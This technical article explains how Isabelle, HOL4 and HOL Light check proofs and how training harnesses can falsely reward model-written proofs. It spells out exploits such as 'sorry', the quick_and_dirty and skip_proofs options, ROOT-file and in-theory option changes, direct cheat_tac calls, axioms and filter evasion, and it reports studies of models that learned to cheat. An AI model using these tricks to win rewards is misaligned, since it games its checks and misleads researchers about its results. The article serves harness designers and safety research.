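# Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light as proof checkers for machine learning: where a model can be rewarded without a proof

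## How Isabelle and the HOL systems decide what counts as a theorem

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking every step of its proofs. The user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and the system either accepts the proof or shows where it fails. Mathematicians use these programs on arguments too long for referees to check by hand, and engineers use them to prove that hardware and software do what their designers intended. Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light are three long-established examples. As Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel recount in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), Isabelle helped to verify Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, and it was used to prove the correctness of an entire operating system kernel, seL4.

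Researchers also use these systems to train and test machine-learning models that write proofs, because nobody has to mark the work. A model proposes a proof, the proof assistant accepts or rejects it, and the training program rewards the model accordingly. This depends on accepted proofs proving exactly what the researchers asked. They usually do, but there are exceptions, which come from particular parts of these systems, and finding them takes some knowledge of how the systems work.

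All three systems work in higher-order logic. First-order logic allows statements about all numbers ("for every n"), and higher-order logic also allows statements about all functions, sets and properties of numbers. Every expression has a type, such as number or truth value, and the systems reject expressions that mix types incorrectly, such as the sum of a number and a truth value.

### From LCF to Isabelle/HOL

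Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light share a design that began as a way to save memory. In the early 1970s, Robin Milner built a proof assistant at Stanford for Dana Scott's Logic for Computable Functions (LCF). It stored every proof in full, and the proofs kept filling the computer's memory. According to *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022), dozens of researchers shared the lab's computer, which could address little more than one megabyte. In Edinburgh, Milner designed a new system, Edinburgh LCF, to perform each step of a proof, keep the result and discard the step.

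Once the proof has been discarded, something else has to guarantee that the result was proved. Milner designed the programming language ML (short for "meta language") for this purpose, and its type system provides the guarantee. The designers promised in the preface to their 1979 book that "all values of type thm must be theorems", however complex the procedures that users wrote on top (quoted in Paulson, 2012, *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*). Other proof assistants, including Rocq and Lean, keep proofs as objects that separate programs can check, and supporters of the two approaches still disagree about whether this is worth the memory.

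Mike Gordon, one of those designers, chose higher-order logic because he wanted to verify hardware. He launched his HOL system in 1986, and by 1991 more than 80 projects were using it. UNSW's *HOL* slides trace its rewrites from HOL88 through HOL90 and hol98 to HOL4. John Harrison wrote HOL Light in the 1990s as a much smaller relative, with source code that a reader can get through in a few hours. Lawrence Paulson had meanwhile started Isabelle as a generic system that could host many logics. Higher-order logic became by far the most important of them, and the combination is called Isabelle/HOL. The project's home page, *Isabelle*, by Nipkow, Paulson and colleagues, lists Isabelle2026, from October 2026, as the current release.

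### Theorems as a protected type

An abstract type hides how data is stored and lets other code use it only through a few operations. Paulson and colleagues give the example of a dictionary, which might be a balanced tree internally but can be reached only through operations such as insert, look up and delete. The compiler rejects any program that tries to bypass these operations.

Milner made "theorem" an abstract type, `thm`, whose operations are the inference rules of the logic. A program can obtain a `thm` only by naming an axiom or by applying a rule to theorems it already has. The module that defines the type is the trusted core, or kernel, and the rest of the prover must use it to create theorems.

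*The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 2001) illustrates the idea with a toy prover for equations. Its kernel exports seven functions, six of which return theorems. For example, `refl` takes a term t and returns the theorem t = t, `sym` turns s = t into t = s, and `trans` combines s = t and t = u into s = u. The seventh splits a theorem into its assumptions and conclusion so that other code can read them. The kernel exports no function that builds a theorem from arbitrary assumptions and an arbitrary conclusion.

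The real HOL Light kernel isn't much more elaborate. Debian's copy of its source, *fusion.ml* (2012), represents a theorem as a list of assumptions paired with a conclusion, and the module's signature hides this representation from the rest of the program. Harrison's slides for the ITP School 2023 list all ten primitive rules on two pages, and most of the rules concern equality or substitution. HOL Light defines even "and" and "implies" from equality and derives their rules.

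Unlike HOL4 and HOL Light, Isabelle has a kernel that implements a small framework logic called Pure, with rules for "for all" and "implies" and a notion of equality. Isabelle/HOL states the axioms of higher-order logic inside that framework. Isabelle still follows the same principle as the other two systems. *Primitive logic*, a chapter of the manual *The Isabelle/Isar Implementation* (Wenzel, 2025), describes `thm` as an abstract datatype whose values come only from the basic operations of one module.

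### A derivation in two steps

The statement "A implies A" is about the smallest theorem worth proving. In Isabelle's kernel it takes two rules. The first, `assume`, takes any proposition A and returns the theorem A ⊢ A. The symbol ⊢ separates assumptions on the left from the conclusion on the right, so this reads "assuming A, we have A". The second rule, implication introduction, moves an assumption across the ⊢ and puts it in front of the conclusion as a condition. Applied to A ⊢ A, it returns ⊢ A ⟹ A, with nothing left on the assumption side. As a program:

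```
val ct  = Thm.cterm_of ctxt A       (* check that A is well formed *)
val th1 = Thm.assume ct             (* A ⊢ A *)
val th2 = Thm.implies_intr ct th1   (* ⊢ A ⟹ A *)
```

Assuming something false does no harm, because the assumption stays attached to the resulting theorem. In *HOL Light Tutorial*, Harrison and Lee (2025) apply HOL Light's assumption rule to the formula 2 + 2 = 5, and the prover returns the theorem 2 + 2 = 5 ⊢ 2 + 2 = 5. A program can move the assumption into the conclusion, which gives "if 2 + 2 = 5 then 2 + 2 = 5", but no rule simply deletes it.

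Users don't prove serious theorems at this level. They rely on tactics, which are programs that work backwards from a goal. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals that are supposed to be enough to establish it, along with a justification, which is a function that turns theorems proving the subgoals into a theorem proving the goal. Tactics lie outside the kernel, and anybody can write one in the prover's host language, which is Standard ML for Isabelle and HOL4 and OCaml for HOL Light.

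Suppose a faulty tactic takes the goal 2 + 2 = 5 and reports that no subgoals remain. This report doesn't create a theorem. To finish the proof, the system calls the tactic's justification, which has to return a value of type `thm`, and only the kernel's rules can produce one. The justification may therefore raise an exception or run forever. It may also return a valid theorem that isn't the one the user wanted, such as 2 + 2 = 5 ⊢ 2 + 2 = 5, which has the right conclusion but an extra assumption. The code that called the tactic has to check for this, and that code is also outside the kernel. Wenzel's *Interactive Theorem Provers from the perspective of Isabelle/Isar* gives the general rule that a tool may fail or diverge, "but cannot return wrong results". This is right if "wrong" means "not a theorem", but a tool can still return a different theorem from the one the user wanted.

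The guarantee is also only as good as the host language's protection of the theorem type. Wenzel considers HOL Light's kernel not fully secure because of weaknesses in OCaml. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, advises anyone who cares most about soundness to choose HOL Light or HOL4, since Isabelle has had more bugs than either, though still few. The two judgements are compatible, because a kernel can have the right rules even if its host language protects the type poorly. A mathematician has little reason to test that protection, but a model that writes OCaml during training tests it constantly.

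### What a user writes

An Isabelle user works in theory files. This one is complete:

```
theory Tiny
  imports Main
begin

lemma self_implication: "A ⟶ A"
proof
  assume A
  then show A .
qed

lemma append_nothing: "xs @ [] = xs"
  by (induct xs) simp_all

end
```

The first two lines name the theory and load the standard library. Each `lemma` line gives a statement in quotation marks, and its proof follows. The first proof is the derivation above in readable form. It assumes A and shows A, which establishes the implication. The arrow ⟶ is Isabelle/HOL's own implication, which a library rule connects to the framework's ⟹. The second lemma is that adding an empty list to the end of a list leaves the list unchanged. Its proof splits into two cases by induction on the list and uses the simplifier, a large tool for rewriting expressions, to prove both.

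None of this text can establish a theorem by itself. An interpreter reduces it to kernel steps, and the simplifier, like everything else, has to produce its results through `thm`. HOL4 and HOL Light traditionally don't have a separate proof language of this kind. Their input is ordinary ML code, so a model that writes a HOL Light proof is writing a program that the harness has to run.

### Three layers behind a verdict

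The kernel checks only whether a step follows from its rules. It returns a theorem if the step does and raises an exception if it doesn't. Two layers of software separate the kernel from the experimenter who reads "solved" on a score sheet.

Isabelle's kernel runs inside a session. In an interactive session, a person edits a theory and the prover marks errors as they appear. For unattended work, the batch command `isabelle build` processes whole theory files and reports success or failure. The session's settings also determine how strictly proofs are checked. Isabelle can skip proofs and check only the definitions and statements, or run in a "quick-and-dirty" mode, where tools may put axioms in place of real inferences. By default it sends every inference through the kernel. On request it also stores the proofs, which Wenzel says takes two to ten times as much time and space. What a successful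 build means therefore depends on settings made outside the kernel.

The outermost layer is the harness, the program that feeds a model's output to the prover and decides whether to count a success. It pastes the proof into a file, starts the prover, enforces a time limit and interprets the prover's output. It should also check that the file still contains the target statement, the exact theorem the model was supposed to prove. Researchers write harnesses for particular experiments, so this layer has had much less scrutiny than a kernel that thousands of people have used for decades.

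*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the same situation for Lean, a newer proof assistant that many machine-learning provers target. It traces five steps from an informal problem to a reported score. The kernel operates at only one of them, and the steps before and after it must be validated by other means.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned high rewards. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the usual set-up for theorem proving, in which the model sees the current state of the proof, each tactic is an action, and the proof assistant's acceptance or rejection is the main reward. Other systems write the whole proof at once. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), a Lean prover, earns one reward for output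 in the right format and another that depends on whether the proof compiles.

Expert iteration achieves a similar result with a simpler method. The model writes many attempts, the harness keeps those that the prover accepts, the researchers fine-tune the model on them, and the cycle repeats. Best-of-many search omits the training. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at one theorem, and the first accepted proof counts.

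All these methods rely on the harness, which sometimes records a success when the model has not proved the target statement. We call this a false acceptance, and a reward exploit if training or selection then reinforces it.

Even rare false acceptances become likely over many attempts. If each independent attempt at a theorem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being falsely accepted, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 10,000 attempts, one is practically certain. False proofs also make up a larger share of accepted proofs when the theorem is harder, so the most impressive results on a benchmark most need a second look. If the model finds a real proof once in ten attempts, about 1% of the accepted proofs are false. If it finds one only once in 10,000 attempts, about 91% are false.

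Training can make matters worse, since the reward is the same either way. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the share of accepted errors grows. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the general name for training against an automatic checker.) Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an answer and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Write s for the average direction in which the model's parameters must move to make a class of answer likelier, with subscripts H for accepted errors, G for correct answers and N for rejected ones. Under an idealised, noise-free version of training, the log-odds of errors against correct answers change at the rate

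p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The second term in the brackets is never negative and grows with q, so the more of the reward errors already earn, the more this term raises their share. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when training that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. If it is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the errors from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so detecting them requires outside information about correctness.

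*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small share of cheating examples in the training data can lead a model to cheat often. The models in the experiment had to solve arithmetic puzzles inside a program that came with its own test file, which they could edit. A stronger model wrote 16,000 example solutions, and the experimenters kept the 15,599 that passed the test, the same filter that expert iteration applies. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on this data and a further round of reinforcement learning, one seven-billion-parameter model cheated in 96% of cases. However, another model of similar size hardly ever cheated after the same training, and only two of the eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning learned to cheat.

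Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe two rival accounts, one in which training amplifies errors and one in which it only passes on those the model already made. Theory supports the second account. If training finds the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the original model, it raises the probability of all accepted answers by the same factor, so the proportion of right and wrong answers among them does not change.

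Real training takes small steps on parameters that every problem shares, and Li and colleagues find that this changes the outcome. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were false. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, because all the problems that rejected the answer made the network less likely to give it. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, the share ended at 16%. That rise is within the noise, but at the next larger step size the share rose by about 60 percentage points, and the rise appeared in all ten runs.

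A misprinted benchmark problem affects only one theorem, but a placeholder that the harness overlooks works on every theorem in the training set. So does a kernel bug that yields a contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction. Provers are also deterministic, so a trick that works once will work again, and reassuring results about random noise in the reward don't obviously apply. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested a checker systematically biased towards acceptance, and training against it reduced real performance in every replication.

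### Four kinds of false acceptance

The rarest kind of failure is a kernel accepting a proof of something false. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, is false. Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it. Paulson reports that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. He attributes such bugs to kernels that do too much, and notes that the HOL systems build recursive functions and data types outside the kernel, where mistakes cannot introduce contradictions.

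Much more often, the kernel is sound but the theorem depends on something that nobody proved. Isabelle's `sorry` command accepts a statement as a theorem without a proof (`oops` abandons the statement and leaves no theorem). An oracle has a similar effect, because it is a procedure whose theorems the kernel accepts without deriving them. Isabelle's kernel tags every theorem that depends on an oracle, so a harness can check for these tags.

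An attempt can also be counted as a success when there is no theorem at all, perhaps because the prover stopped early or the harness misread its output. The documented case is again from Lean. In versions before 4.20.0, a library-search command called `apply?` could report success although no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three claimed proofs that relied on this by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller version of the model had learned to exploit the flaw and the larger had not, which would explain why the smaller one did better on some problems. This is a plausible guess from the pattern of results. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that the smaller model did it again during a proof search. Its attempt at a 1997 Putnam competition problem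 compiled and passed a scan for the word `sorry`, but a listing of the axioms it depended on included Lean's placeholder axiom. This suggests that a theorem did exist but rested on an unproved assumption, so it isn't always easy to separate a missing theorem from an unproved one.

Finally, a model can give a genuine proof of a theorem other than the intended one. It can weaken the statement, redefine a word used in it, or prove an easier lemma under the expected name. The kernel can't prevent this because it has no record of the intended statement. In 2022, Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how formulas appear on screen. He thought that guarding against such things "smacks of paranoia", but it seems more reasonable when the proofs come from a model whose only reward is for having them accepted.

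A badly translated problem is a separate matter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five Lean benchmarks and their offshoots and found nearly 400 certified defects, including false statements and statements that hold trivially because their assumptions contradict each other. A model that proves one of these trivial statements has proved its target, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the statement.

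## Unproved placeholders and the faulty Isabelle2025-1 release

People usually write the main steps of a long formal proof first, check that these add up to the theorem, and fill the gaps later. In Isabelle, they can mark the gaps with the command `sorry`, which the reference manual calls a "fake proof" and recommends for experiments and top-down work. Any language model trained on a lot of Isabelle code has probably encountered this use, so it is likely to write `sorry` even if the reward doesn't encourage it, whereas finding a kernel bug takes luck or ingenuity.

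### How `sorry` closes a goal

The code behind the command, *Pure/skip_proof.ML* (Makarius, 2023), takes up less than a page. Makarius Wenzel, who wrote it, signs much of his Isabelle code and most of his announcements with his first name. The code registers an oracle named `skip_proof`. Most oracles do some calculation before they declare a theorem, but this one takes any well-formed proposition, true or false, and returns it as a theorem. An ill-formed proposition, such as one that adds a number to a truth value, still causes an error.

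A tactic named `cheat_tac` uses this oracle to close a goal. Suppose a proof has assumed A and now has to show B, and the user writes `sorry`. The tactic collects the assumptions in force, here just A, and puts them in front of the goal as conditions. It sends the result, A ⟹ B, to the oracle and does the rest with ordinary kernel rules:

```
⊢ A ⟹ B      from the oracle, with no proof
A ⊢ A        from the kernel's assumption rule
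A ⊢ B        from the two lines above
```

A real proof of B from A would end in the same last line. The assumption A stays attached, and the surrounding proof handles it as usual. Each `sorry` adds one unproved claim, and the kernel checks everything around it. This is useful to people because an outline with three gaps reduces the theorem to three smaller problems. But the finished theorem looks exactly like a proved one, and the only trace of the gap is the oracle tag, which passes to every theorem that depends on the gap.

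In Isabelle's 2005 version, the oracle itself tested whether the user had permission to skip a proof, and if not, refused with the message "Proof may be skipped in quick_and_dirty mode only!" The 2023 file has no such test; the code that handles the `sorry` command now does it. Theory files can also contain ML code, and ML code that calls `cheat_tac` directly bypasses that test, although it can't avoid the tag.

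### Why `oops` is different

The `oops` command also ends an unfinished proof, but it leaves no theorem for later proofs to cite. Authors use it to show partial or failed attempts in a document without claiming anything false.

`oops` abandons a proof without recording the theorem, so a file that states the target and immediately follows it with `oops` builds without errors. A model can be rewarded for such a file only if the harness treats the absence of errors as success. If the harness looks up the theorem by name after the build, the lookup will fail because the theorem doesn't exist.

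However, a model can't use `oops` to hide a failed tactic in a batch build. Buday (2016) wanted to print a failed proof attempt in a document, and put `oops` after the step that failed. In the editor, Isabelle reported the failure and carried on. The batch build stopped with the same error, even with `quick_and_dirty` turned on. Wenzel replied that batch builds don't recover from errors. Andreas Lochbihler, another Isabelle developer, added that every step before the `oops` has to succeed.

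### Where the permission comes from

According to the reference manual, Isabelle accepts `sorry` in interactive sessions, and elsewhere only if the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. The option is off by default, so a batch build should reject any file that uses `sorry`.

Users can change that default in several places. According to *The Isabelle System Manual* (Wenzel, 2025), the environment variable `ISABELLE_BUILD_OPTIONS` can supply options to every build, and the `-o` switch can supply them to a single build. A session's ROOT file, which lists the theories to build, can set options for the whole session or for one block of theories. The `isabelle options` tool prints an option's value, but it doesn't include settings from ROOT files. A model that can write to the ROOT file can therefore change the options used to check its own proofs, so the harness should supply that file itself.

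Options set for a session in a ROOT file don't carry over to sessions built on top of it, and a session's own options apply only to its new files. A strict session can therefore build on a lenient parent and use the parent's unproved lemmas without raising an error.

A theory can also change the `quick_and_dirty` option itself. An earlier revision of Makarius's *Pure/skip_proof.ML* declares it as a configuration option, and *Generic tools and packages*, a chapter of an Isabelle manual, explains that users can change such an option inside a theory through an attribute with the same name. The reference manual's entry for `sorry` also refers to `quick_and_dirty` as an attribute. So a submitted file can enable `sorry`, and the build then succeeds even though the harness started it with the right settings. A successful build rules out `sorry` only if the harness also ensures that the file does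 not change the option.

Under `quick_and_dirty`, Isabelle still runs the proofs that a user has written, and a bad step still fails, as Buday found. The separate option `skip_proofs` replaces these proofs with an implicit `sorry` without running them, so a wrong proof passes as easily as a right one. The exception is goals that contain unknowns for the proof to fill in, because their final statement isn't determined until the proof has run.

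`skip_proofs` used to work only when `quick_and_dirty` was also on. Isabelle's *more ambitious Goal.skip_proofs* (2013), a change to the source code, removed that requirement for the benefit of the editor. The developers' test session for skipped proofs had set both options, but from then on it set only `skip_proofs`. An experimenter who has confirmed that `quick_and_dirty` is off therefore hasn't confirmed that Isabelle is checking proofs. The most likely accident is that somebody turns on `skip_proofs` to load a large library quickly and leaves it on for the evaluation.

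| The submission contains | Batch build, default settings | With `quick_and_dirty` | With `skip_proofs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` | fails | succeeds, theorem tagged | succeeds, theorem tagged |
| a proof with a failing step | fails | fails | succeeds, theorem tagged |
| `oops` right after the statement | succeeds, no theorem | succeeds, no theorem | succeeds, no theorem |

### Isabelle2025-1

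For about a month, batch builds in the current release of Isabelle, Isabelle2025-1, accepted `sorry` with `quick_and_dirty` off, contrary to the first entry in this table. *Release Candidates for Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2025) gives 17 December 2025 as the date of the final version, after four official release candidates. Makarius replaced it with Isabelle2025-2 on 19 January 2026 because of "a notable confusion of options for isabelle build", as he explained in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026).

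The confusion involved a feature for people who read theories in an editor. In November 2025, Makarius (2025) announced in *updates on Isabelle/VSCode* that editors could now load the messages stored during an earlier build. A user who opened a library theory would see its output without processing the file again. The option `show_results`, on by default, controls whether the build stores the results that commands print.

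With `show_results` on, the build treated the commands in a theory as interactive, presumably because Isabelle normally prints such results only when somebody is watching. Isabelle allows `sorry` if the command is interactive or if `quick_and_dirty` is on. Since every command in a default build now counted as interactive, the build accepted `sorry` whatever the value of `quick_and_dirty`. An experimenter who printed that value would have seen `false`, the correct and documented default, even though the build was accepting fake proofs.

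Moving the test back inside the oracle might not have prevented this. In Isabelle's 2005 code, the `sorry` command itself temporarily set the `quick_and_dirty` flag before calling the tactic, so a command wrongly treated as interactive would probably have been accepted there too. The kernel wasn't at fault in either design. In Isabelle2025-1 it recorded the oracle on every theorem proved with `sorry`, and anyone who checked the tags would have found it.

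Users of the faulty release can restore the proper behaviour by running `isabelle build -o show_results=false`, but Makarius recommends the newer version. He last had to replace a release this way in 2013, when there were many more changes to make. In January he planned to remove the interactive mode for commands, one of several "odd historic options", and use the ordinary system options instead. He had already begun to remove related code. Five days earlier, *Thy_Info.use_thy_legacy removed* (Makarius, 2026) announced the removal of an old way of loading theories that bypassed the normal build.

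A harness that ran `isabelle build` on Isabelle2025-1 and counted an exit status of zero as a success would have rewarded any file that contained the target statement followed by `sorry`, even if the target was false. Comparing the statement with the original would not have caught this, because the model had no need to alter it. The harness would also have rewarded a long, mostly genuine proof with `sorry` at the one difficult step. This case is probably more common, because an ordinary proof outline looks like this. A reader who skims the proof could easily miss the `sorry`.

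This is about as harmful to training as a false acceptance can be, because the same trick works on every theorem. The trick is also short and the model can already produce it, so training could reinforce it without a lucky discovery first.

The announcement doesn't name any affected project, and no research group seems to have reported one. The damage was probably small. The faulty release was current for only 33 days, over the Christmas holidays, and a harness that drives Isabelle interactively has always needed its own check for `sorry`, since interactive sessions permit it. Still, the lack of reports is weak evidence, because an affected experiment would have looked successful and researchers seldom investigate why their model did so well.

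Isabelle's *Website archive* still lists Isabelle2025-1 among the past versions, and researchers tend to stay on one version for a whole project so that their results remain comparable. Both releases share one version of the Archive of Formal Proofs, the main public collection of Isabelle theories, as Wenzel (2026) notes. A group can therefore rerun its accepted proofs under Isabelle2025-2 without porting anything and see which ones now fail at a `sorry`.

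### Honest theorems with the `skip_proof` tag

The obvious lesson is to stop relying on the build for this and to check each theorem's oracle tag. That works well with `quick_and_dirty` off. With the option on, honest theorems can carry the tag as well, as Isabelle users have discovered with theories as small as this one:

```
fun zero_of :: "nat ⇒ nat" where
  "zero_of n = 0"

lemma same_value: "zero_of 5 = zero_of 7"
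  by auto
```

The function returns 0 for every number, so its values at 5 and 7 are equal. The `auto` method proves this by replacing both sides with 0. The file contains no `sorry`, and the proof is complete.

However, the equation `zero_of n = 0` isn't an axiom. The `fun` command has to construct the function out of existing ones and then prove that it satisfies the equation the user wrote. This can be slow for a large definition, and `quick_and_dirty` exists partly to save that time. Its official description is that some tools will omit some proofs. In the 2005 source, these tools can call a helper function that runs the real proof if the option is off and `cheat_tac` if it is on. Commands that define data types take similar shortcuts.

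So with `quick_and_dirty` on, the defining equation comes from the `skip_proof` oracle. The `auto` method uses the equation, and `same_value` inherits the tag. One user added a check to a similar file that raised an error if the theorem depended on a skipped proof. The check failed in a batch build with `quick_and_dirty` on, but the same file went through in an interactive session. The option being off in the editor would explain the difference. Interactive sessions allow `sorry` without the option, so nobody needs to turn it on there, and with it off, `fun` carries out its proofs.

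The skipped proofs are routine ones that the tool would normally complete, so skipping them is unlikely to let in anything false, but it leaves the same tag as `sorry`. A research group might turn on `quick_and_dirty` so that its model can submit outlines with gaps, and then reject every tagged theorem when counting finished proofs. This would also reject correct proofs. Pure mathematics might lose few of them, but program verification would lose more, because almost every theorem there is about a function that the file has just defined.

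Turning the option off around the affected definitions seems to be the only way to stop the tools from skipping their proofs. It is simpler to use `quick_and_dirty` only for outlines and to rebuild each finished proof without it. The parent sessions also need to be built without it, because a library built with the option on will pass its tags to everything that uses the library. Isabelle2025-1 didn't have this problem, because the option itself stayed off. `fun` should therefore have done its proofs as usual, and the tag would have marked only the theorems that really depended on `sorry`.

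### Searching for the word

As a sensible first check, a harness can also search the submission for `sorry` before starting the prover and reject the file if the word appears. The search takes almost no time and doesn't depend on Isabelle's settings or the installed release. It catches a model's ordinary uses of the command, including one in the middle of a long proof, and would have protected an experiment on Isabelle2025-1.

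Filtering out files that contain "sorry" also rejects some that don't use it to skip a proof. In Wenzel's `skip_proof.ML`, the word appears only in a comment. A theory that Kubota posted to a mailing list defines a command, `check_sorry`, which warns the user if a theorem depends on the oracle. A filter that matches the letters anywhere would reject that theory because of the command's name, and one that matches only whole words would still reject it because the warning text contains "sorry" as a separate word. Models often explain their proofs in comments, and a correct proof would get no reward if the comment above it said "no sorry needed here".

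Removing comments and quoted text before the search would prevent some wrong rejections, but the filter then has to parse Isabelle's syntax exactly as Isabelle does. Comments can contain other comments, so a filter that stops at the first closing mark will treat the rest of the outer comment as code. A filter that mistakes code for a comment will delete it before the search and may miss a real `sorry`. For training, it is probably better to accept some wrong rejections. They discard correct proofs and perhaps teach the model to avoid a word, but a reliable way past the filter would let the model earn a reward on every problem without proving anything.

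The filter reads only what the model submitted, so it misses a `sorry` in a theory that the submission imports. It also misses `oops` unless that is on the list too. The proofs that `fun` skips under `quick_and_dirty` leave no word in the file for the filter to match, and neither does `skip_proofs`. ML code can call the tactic under its own name, and a theory can define new commands, as Kubota's does, so no list of forbidden words is complete. Lean has the same problem. *Strange module system sorries* (Broshi 2026) describes a file that compiles without the word `sorry` anywhere in its source, although Lean still marks the theorem as using `sorry`.

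Isabelle's own developers once removed every `sorry` from a set of lemmas without proving any of them. An example theory about linked lists in computer memory had used `sorry` for its basic lemmas and had turned on `quick_and_dirty` in its own text. Isabelle's *do not touch quick_and_dirty* (2007) deleted that line, declared an axiom named `unproven`, and made the lemmas cite it. The file no longer needed a special mode, and the axiom's name makes clear that the developers meant no deception. But the lemmas were still unproved, and a search for `sorry` would no longer find them. A check of oracle tags would also miss them, because an axiom isn't an oracle.

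## Oracles and proofs by running compiled code

Axioms and oracles both let Isabelle accept theorems without deriving them. An axiom is a proposition that the user writes down, while an oracle is a function, supplied by the user, that can produce new propositions as a proof needs them. Isabelle's implementation manual describes this as producing axioms on the fly. The practical difference is that the kernel's tags record the use of oracles but not of axioms.

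Oracles exist because some calculations are very slow when every step goes through the kernel, and other programs already do them well. Isabelle's *tuned section "Oracles"* (2008), a revision of the reference manual, gives model checkers and computer algebra systems as examples, and leaves the user to decide whether such a program is trustworthy enough. *ExternalSolver*, part of a guide to programming Isabelle, recommends oracles to readers who want a fast new decision procedure and "do not care whether it is sound".

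### Registering an oracle

A theory registers an oracle with the `oracle` command, and a tool written in ML can call `Thm.add_oracle`. Both take a name and a function of type `'a -> cterm`, which turns an input into a well-formed proposition. Isabelle returns a function of type `'a -> thm`, which turns the same input into a theorem. According to Isabelle's *simplified oracle interface*, Isabelle does not internally check that the results are correct.

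Isabelle comes with an example oracle, `Iff_Oracle.thy`. Its function takes a number n and returns the proposition P ⟷ P ⟷ … ⟷ P, with n copies of P. This is true when n is even, and the function rejects odd numbers. Without that check, the oracle would turn the number 3 into the theorem P ⟷ P ⟷ P, which is equivalent to P itself. The kernel would accept it because the proposition is well formed.

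### One tag in three lemmas

In this theory, only the first lemma uses an oracle:

```
theory Trace
  imports Main
begin

lemma reversed: "rev [True, False] = [False, True]"
  by eval

lemma flipped: "[False, True] = rev [True, False]"
  by (rule reversed [symmetric])

lemma same_length: "length [False, True] = length (rev [True, False])"
  by (simp only: flipped)

thm_oracles same_length

end
```

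The `eval` method proves `reversed` by running compiled code, and the theorem gets the evaluation oracle's tag. The second lemma, `flipped`, uses a library rule to swap the two sides of the equation. In Isabelle's kernel source, *Pure/thm.ML*, each inference rule builds the derivation record of its result from the records of its premises. For example, the rule `combination` takes f ≡ g and t ≡ u, returns f t ≡ g u, and merges the two records. So `flipped` inherits the tag from `reversed`, and `same_length` inherits it from `flipped`. The last command therefore lists the evaluation oracle for `same_length`, even though that lemma is two steps away from the `eval`.

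The tag depends on how the statement was proved. Isabelle's simplifier could easily prove `same_length` without the other two lemmas, and that proof would have no tag.

wenzelm (2019), in *added command 'thm_oracles'*, introduced the command (the name is Makarius Wenzel's user name). It only prints a list, and a batch build succeeds whatever the list contains. A harness therefore has to read the output, or make the build fail with a few lines of ML:

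```
ML ‹
  if null (Thm_Deps.all_oracles [@{thm same_length}]) then ()
  else error "same_length depends on an oracle"
›
```

A narrower function, `Thm_Deps.has_skip_proof`, checks only for the oracle behind `sorry`, so it would not flag `same_length`. The kernel always records the names of oracles. If the setting `Proofterm.proofs` is at least 1 when an oracle runs, the kernel also records the proposition the oracle declared and where in the source it did so.

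Before August 2019, Isabelle could lose the tag for an unproved claim when a proof used that claim through a type class. A type class groups types, such as those whose values have an order, and Isabelle checks membership automatically during a proof. Makarius (2019), in *oracle/thm dependencies for class instantiations*, gives a test theory with a class of types that have exactly one value. The theory declares a new type about which nothing is known, uses `sorry` to put it in the class, and then proves that any two values of the type are equal. That last proof depends on the unproved claim through the membership check, although it contains no `sorry` and cites no lemma that does. The fix made Isabelle 2% to 10% slower. Makarius wrote only after the fix, 23 years after Paulson added oracles, that "we can now officially claim that oracles are tracked by the inference kernel". An experiment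 on Isabelle2019 or an earlier release can't rely on the tags in the same way.

### Axioms

A theory can also declare the target statement as an axiom with the `axiomatization` command and then cite that axiom as the proof. The default build accepts the file, and neither a search for `sorry` nor `thm_oracles` finds anything, as with the axiom `unproven` in Isabelle's linked-list example. This is probably the easiest false acceptance to overlook when designing a harness, because a check for oracles seems to cover everything unproved.

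Checking for new axioms is harder than checking for oracles because Isabelle also stores definitions as axioms. A definition introduces a new constant c and adds the axiom c ≡ t, where t is an expression that doesn't contain c. A harness that rejected every theory with new axioms would reject every theory that defines anything. The harness has to accept axioms of this form and reject the others, or forbid the commands that declare arbitrary axioms. Isabelle can also store complete proofs on request, which would show the axioms a particular theorem depends on.

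Lean's `#print axioms` command reports, in a single list, the placeholder axiom behind `sorry`, any axioms the user has added, and proofs by compiled code. For example, the command shows that the very short "proof" in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) depends on Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth from `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code much as `eval` does.

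### Three ways to calculate

Evaluation is the oracle that ordinary Isabelle users meet most often. Isabelle can turn definitions into programs because many of them consist of equations, such as "the reverse of the empty list is the empty list". It keeps these code equations for each function and can use them in three ways to simplify an expression t to a result t′, which gives the theorem t ≡ t′.

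The slowest method is `code_simp`, which passes the equations to the simplifier. Every step goes through the kernel, so the result has no oracle tag and requires no trust beyond the kernel.

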